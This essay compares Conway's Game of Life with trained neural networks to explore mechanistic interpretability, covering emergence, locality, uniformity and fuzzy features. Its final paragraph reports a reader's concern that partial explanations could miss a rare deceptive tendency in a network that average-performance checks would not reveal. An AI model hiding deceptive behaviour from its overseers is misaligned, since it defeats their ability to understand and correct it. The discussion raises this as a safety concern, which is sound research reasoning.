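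Cohen and Gilmore's examples of readable Life patterns are logic gates, counters and Turing machines. People designed all of these and knew what each stream of gliders would represent before placing it. Programmers also start with meanings, writing source code to meet their goals before a compiler turns it into 0s and 1s. The talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* points out that training goes from a goal to a set of weights with nothing like source code in between. Cohen and Gilmore are therefore comparing designed patterns with trained networks, and the design could account for the whole difference in readability.

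### A language model built in Life

We can test this by imagining a trained network inside Life. Because Life is universal, some enormous pattern could run a language model. People have already built much smaller computers, including one described by Nicholas Carlini, in *A Simple CPU on the Game of Life*, that took a few minutes to factor the number 15. A pattern that ran a language model would need four main parts:

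1. A memory for the weights, with a block for each 1 and a gap for each 0.
2. Glider circuits that multiply, add and apply the fixed functions.
3. An input, where the user's text arrives as a stream of gliders.
4. An output, where another stream carries the next token and a copy returns to the input.

For the largest GPT-3 model, the memory alone would fill a square about 17 million cells on a side, even if each bit needed only a 10-by-10 patch.

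Someone who knows Conway's rule and can see every cell of this pattern can work out each step exactly. But they can't say why the model gave a certain answer, or whether it would give dangerous advice if someone phrased a question differently. They would first have to discover the gliders, then the circuits, and then the weights, which is where interpretability researchers start.

Conway's rule is short, fixed and public, and every cell of this pattern is visible, yet nobody understands the language model it runs any better than before. Knowing the rule is therefore not enough to understand what a system does. This pattern is hard to understand because it contains a neural network, so the example doesn't show how hard ordinary Life patterns are to understand. A lone glider is far easier to understand than this pattern, and since both follow the same rule, the difference must come from the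 patterns themselves.

Olah doesn't think this makes networks hopeless to understand. An ordinary program can also have far more possible inputs than anyone could try, yet people understand programs because the code is a finite description of what they do for every input. A network's weights are also a finite description. He expects understanding a network to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program, which people have often managed. This precedent is encouraging but imperfect, because programmers tend to organise a program's memory in ways that people find convenient, and nobody did that for a network's weights.

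### Life's rule as the training algorithm

Gradient descent, the usual algorithm for training neural networks, can be written in one line, as can Conway's rule. Training starts from random weights, as many Life experiments start from random cells. Gliders appear in Life, and induction heads, the mechanisms that continue repeated sequences, appear in neural networks, although neither rule specifies them.

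In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compare training to evolution, which also has simple basic principles and produces very intricate results. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that AI systems are "grown more than they are built". He lists cellular automata, along with snowflakes, economies and the development of the human brain, among systems that people understand in principle but not in detail.

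This version of the comparison best explains how a network can have abilities that nobody programmed. But Life, unlike training, has no objective. Each training step changes the weights to reduce the loss, so some sets of weights are better than others. In Life, a grid that fills with glider guns is no better than one that dies out, since both follow the rule. Any purpose comes from people. In *What Can We Learn about Engineering and Innovation from Half a Century*, Wolfram describes how Life enthusiasts usually start with something they want a pattern to do, then arrange known components or search for new ones.

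Training acts as a kind of selection because it tends to strengthen whatever reduces the loss, whereas patterns in Life are filtered only by whether they survive. Blocks are common in ash because they form easily and don't change, not because they are useful for anything. We therefore have a reason to ask what an elaborate structure in a trained network is for, but no such reason to ask this about a block.

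In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), the researcher Naomi Saphra warns that some structures in neural networks may be vestigial, meaning that they developed early in training and no longer matter. For example, image classifiers often have neurons that respond strongly to only one class, such as cats. These neurons look essential, but networks performed better when researchers prevented such neurons from forming during training.

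Saphra therefore recommends studying a network during training as well as after it. If a structure is responsible for an ability, the two should appear at about the same time. In one type of language model, her team saw an internal structure form just before the model rapidly improved at some difficult points of grammar. Timing alone doesn't prove that one caused the other, but it can rule out a structure that appears long after the ability. This evidence is often unavailable because companies rarely release copies of a model from partway through training.

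### Where the knowledge comes from

The largest difference between Life and a language model's training is that training brings in vast amounts of text, while nothing enters a Life grid from outside after the first step. Krakauer and colleagues use this difference to distinguish two kinds of emergence.

In knowledge-out emergence, many simple, nearly identical parts follow simple rules and together produce something complex. In quartz, for example, silicon and oxygen atoms form a crystal with unusual electrical properties that no single atom has and that nobody designed or selected. In knowledge-in emergence, a system such as a brain, an economy or a language model takes in structure from a complex environment. Its parts are not interchangeable, because learning or evolution has adjusted each of them individually.

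A random Life grid is a clear case of knowledge-out emergence. The cells are identical, the rule is short, and the starting grid contains no information about gliders. In a computer built in Life, however, the designers put their knowledge into the starting pattern. The recipe for the 15-glider construction, for instance, is more than 1.6 million bits long. Life therefore has examples of both knowledge-out and knowledge-in emergence, and the designed ones most resemble a trained network.

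The distinction affects how surprised we should be by what a network can do. Gliders can form in a random grid even though the starting cells contain no description of them. A language model that explains the rules of chess has probably been trained on many explanations of them. Krakauer and colleagues argue that the more information about the world the training text contains, the weaker the case for calling a model's abilities emergent. If extensive training effectively programs an ability into a network, they would hardly call it emergent.

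They don't rule out emergence in language models, but they want evidence from inside the network, such as a compact internal description that meets some of their five conditions. This is a reasonable demand, though "programs" is a misleading word for training. Unlike a programmer, a developer who trains a model on a large collection of text usually doesn't know which procedure they are putting in.

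Training data also changes the computation itself, whereas the cells in Life never alter the rule. Each batch of text changes the weights, and the network processes the next batch with the new weights. For example, a network with a single weight, *w* = 1, multiplies its input by *w*, so an input of 2 gives an output of 2. If the correct answer is 6, the squared error is (2*w* − 6)², and its slope at *w* = 1 is −16. With a step size of 0.05, the new weight is 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, and the same input now gives 3.6. If the correct answer had been 0, the slope would have been 8, the new weight 0.6 and the new output 1.2.

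Life's rule never changes, but a network's weights change during training, much as the rules change in the state-dependent automata that Adams and colleagues studied. Early examples can therefore have lasting effects. Saphra found that starting with an easier kind of text can do harm, because a model may learn a simple solution and then memorise the exceptions to it. This difference from Life disappears once training ends and the weights are frozen.

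### An exchange about whether Life is interpretable

An online discussion in 2020 also centered on the role of data. Olah and his colleagues at OpenAI had just published *Zoom In*, an article claiming that networks consist of features connected into circuits, that people can study both rigorously, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. One reader asked whether Life with a random start is interpretable, and what an interpretability tool for it would look like. The reader wrote that a single cell's next state is trivial to predict, but that there is no obvious way to find its state after a million steps except by simulating everything that could affect it.

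Everything that could affect the cell lies in a square about two million cells on a side, and simulating it takes around 10¹⁸ cell updates. That figure overstates the difficulty for a typical start. If Cornu and Hilhorst's formula holds for a random grid of that size, the grid would settle after roughly 35,000 steps, and there would be little need to simulate the rest. A description of the larger objects might also be a more useful interpretation than an exact prediction of one cell. Goucher's census already relies on software that identifies the objects in ash, which is a fair example of an interpretation tool for Life.

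A second reader replied that the question missed what matters. In this reader's view, some computations probably can't be interpreted, such as SHA-256, a standard procedure that scrambles any file into a string of 256 bits, but a network trained on data from the physical world may well reflect that world's structure. The physical world is full of large-scale structures, such as trees and cars, that behave in similar ways even though their details differ. Life has no connection to the real world, so the reader didn't think it was really analogous to such a network.

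The reply is right about why a trained network might be easier to interpret than an arbitrary computation. Heap and colleagues later compared trained and random networks and found some support for this, because the trained ones seemed to have more abstract features. But a network won't necessarily store the structure in its data in a form people can recognise. Networks trained on data unconnected to the real world can also be interpretable. Kazemian and colleagues trained transformers only on cellular automata and could explain how these networks predicted the next state.

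Life itself is a further counterexample. The next people to reply pointed out that it has many stable patterns, and that anyone who learned to recognise them could predict much more. Hashlife, which stores and reuses the results for repeated squares, shows how much repetition there can be. Nothing similar works for SHA-256, because its designers set out to remove any regularity that someone could exploit.

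Life and SHA-256 both have public, deterministic procedures, but Life contains larger objects that help with prediction and SHA-256, as far as anyone knows, doesn't. We therefore can't infer from a public procedure whether a system has such objects, and have to look for them. The Hashlife algorithm is weaker evidence than Life's stable patterns, because it can advance a glider thousands of steps without identifying it as a glider, which makes prediction faster without explaining anything.

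### Locality

A Life cell's next state depends only on itself and its eight neighbours, so to explain why a cell is alive after 100 steps, we need to consider at most the 201 by 201 square of cells around it. In a transformer, attention can bring in information from any earlier token in a single layer, so we can't rule out most of the text in advance. This makes networks harder to interpret, though their short chain of causes helps. A model with 100 layers produces each new token in one pass through those layers, whereas a Life computer may need millions of steps to do a simple sum.

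Cohen and Gilmore tried adding some of Life's locality to networks. In one test, they arranged the units of each layer in a grid that matched the input image. A rule then adjusted each unit's output according to the average activity of its eight neighbours in the layer's input. The rule was a smooth version of B5/S3, in which cells are born with five live neighbours and survive with three. Training changed the network's weights as usual but left the rule fixed.

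The patterns of activity became much smoother and kept the shape of the handwritten digit through all ten layers. Across the experiments, the modified networks also handled noisy images better but were somewhat less accurate on clean ones. But smoothness is a poor measure of how well anyone understands a network. On a scale from 0 to 1, B5/S3 scored 0.94 for smoothness, while another rule scored 0.95 by spreading the digit into a blob that filled most of the grid. Cohen and Gilmore hoped that local rules might eventually lead to simple large-scale laws for networks, but acknowledged that they hadn't found any. They also didn't test language models, in which units have no natural neighbours.

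### Uniformity

Because Conway's rule is the same across the grid, someone who works out how a glider behaves in one place knows how it behaves anywhere else. A network's layers have different weights, so researchers can infer little about a neuron in the twentieth layer from the role of the neuron in the same position in the fifth. They have to study each layer separately, which makes networks much harder to interpret.

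Transformers are uniform in one direction, along the text, because they apply the same weights at every position. An induction head that works on the tenth token can also work on the thousandth. *Zoom In* claims that similar features and circuits form in different networks. If that holds widely, it would help even more, because researchers could reuse some of what they learned from one model when studying the next.

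Life also has fewer things to learn than a neural network does. About a dozen types of object make up the great majority of its ash. According to Amodei, Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model from 2024, and thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

### Exact gliders and approximate features

Every undisturbed glider goes through the same four stages, and a group of cells either is a glider or isn't. Features in neural networks are much less definite. They can be active to any degree. Lindsey and colleagues also call their notion of a feature "fuzzy" and say it changes as their tools improve.

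The researchers built a replacement for part of Claude 3.5 Haiku out of 30 million features, and added correction terms, which nobody can interpret, wherever the replacement differed from the original. They then traced how the features affected one another. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped produce the answer "Austin". To check this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features instead, which changed the answer to "Sacramento".

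In this case the features behaved like reliable parts, much as a glider does. But some substitutions needed a stronger intervention, particularly when the new place wasn't an American state. The method also gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the texts they tried, and even those covered a small fraction of what the model was doing. This makes networks harder to interpret than Life, where a description in terms of gliders is exact until a glider runs into something.

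Some of the fuzziness may come from the tools and older network designs. Cammarata, who thinks most neurons are understandable as they are, re-examined InceptionV1, an image network in which researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer. He reports that after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He presents his broader conclusion as a working hypothesis, but this result suggests that designers' choices partly determine how hard a network is to interpret.

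Approximate descriptions often work better for neural networks than for Life. A single stray cell can wreck a machine in Life, so a description that gets one cell wrong may be useless a few steps later. But the model in the Goodfire test got only slightly worse without most of its neuron activations, so an explanation of a network that leaves out many small effects can still be nearly right on average.

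Readers of *Zoom In* saw the danger in relying on such averages. One worried that researchers might explain 95 per cent of a network's weights and miss something important in the other 5 per cent, such as a tendency to deceive. Another suggested writing a separate program that reproduced only the part researchers understood, then measuring how much worse it performed than the network. A large drop would show that the explanation was incomplete, but a small drop would be less informative, because a behaviour that appears only on rare inputs hardly affects average performance.
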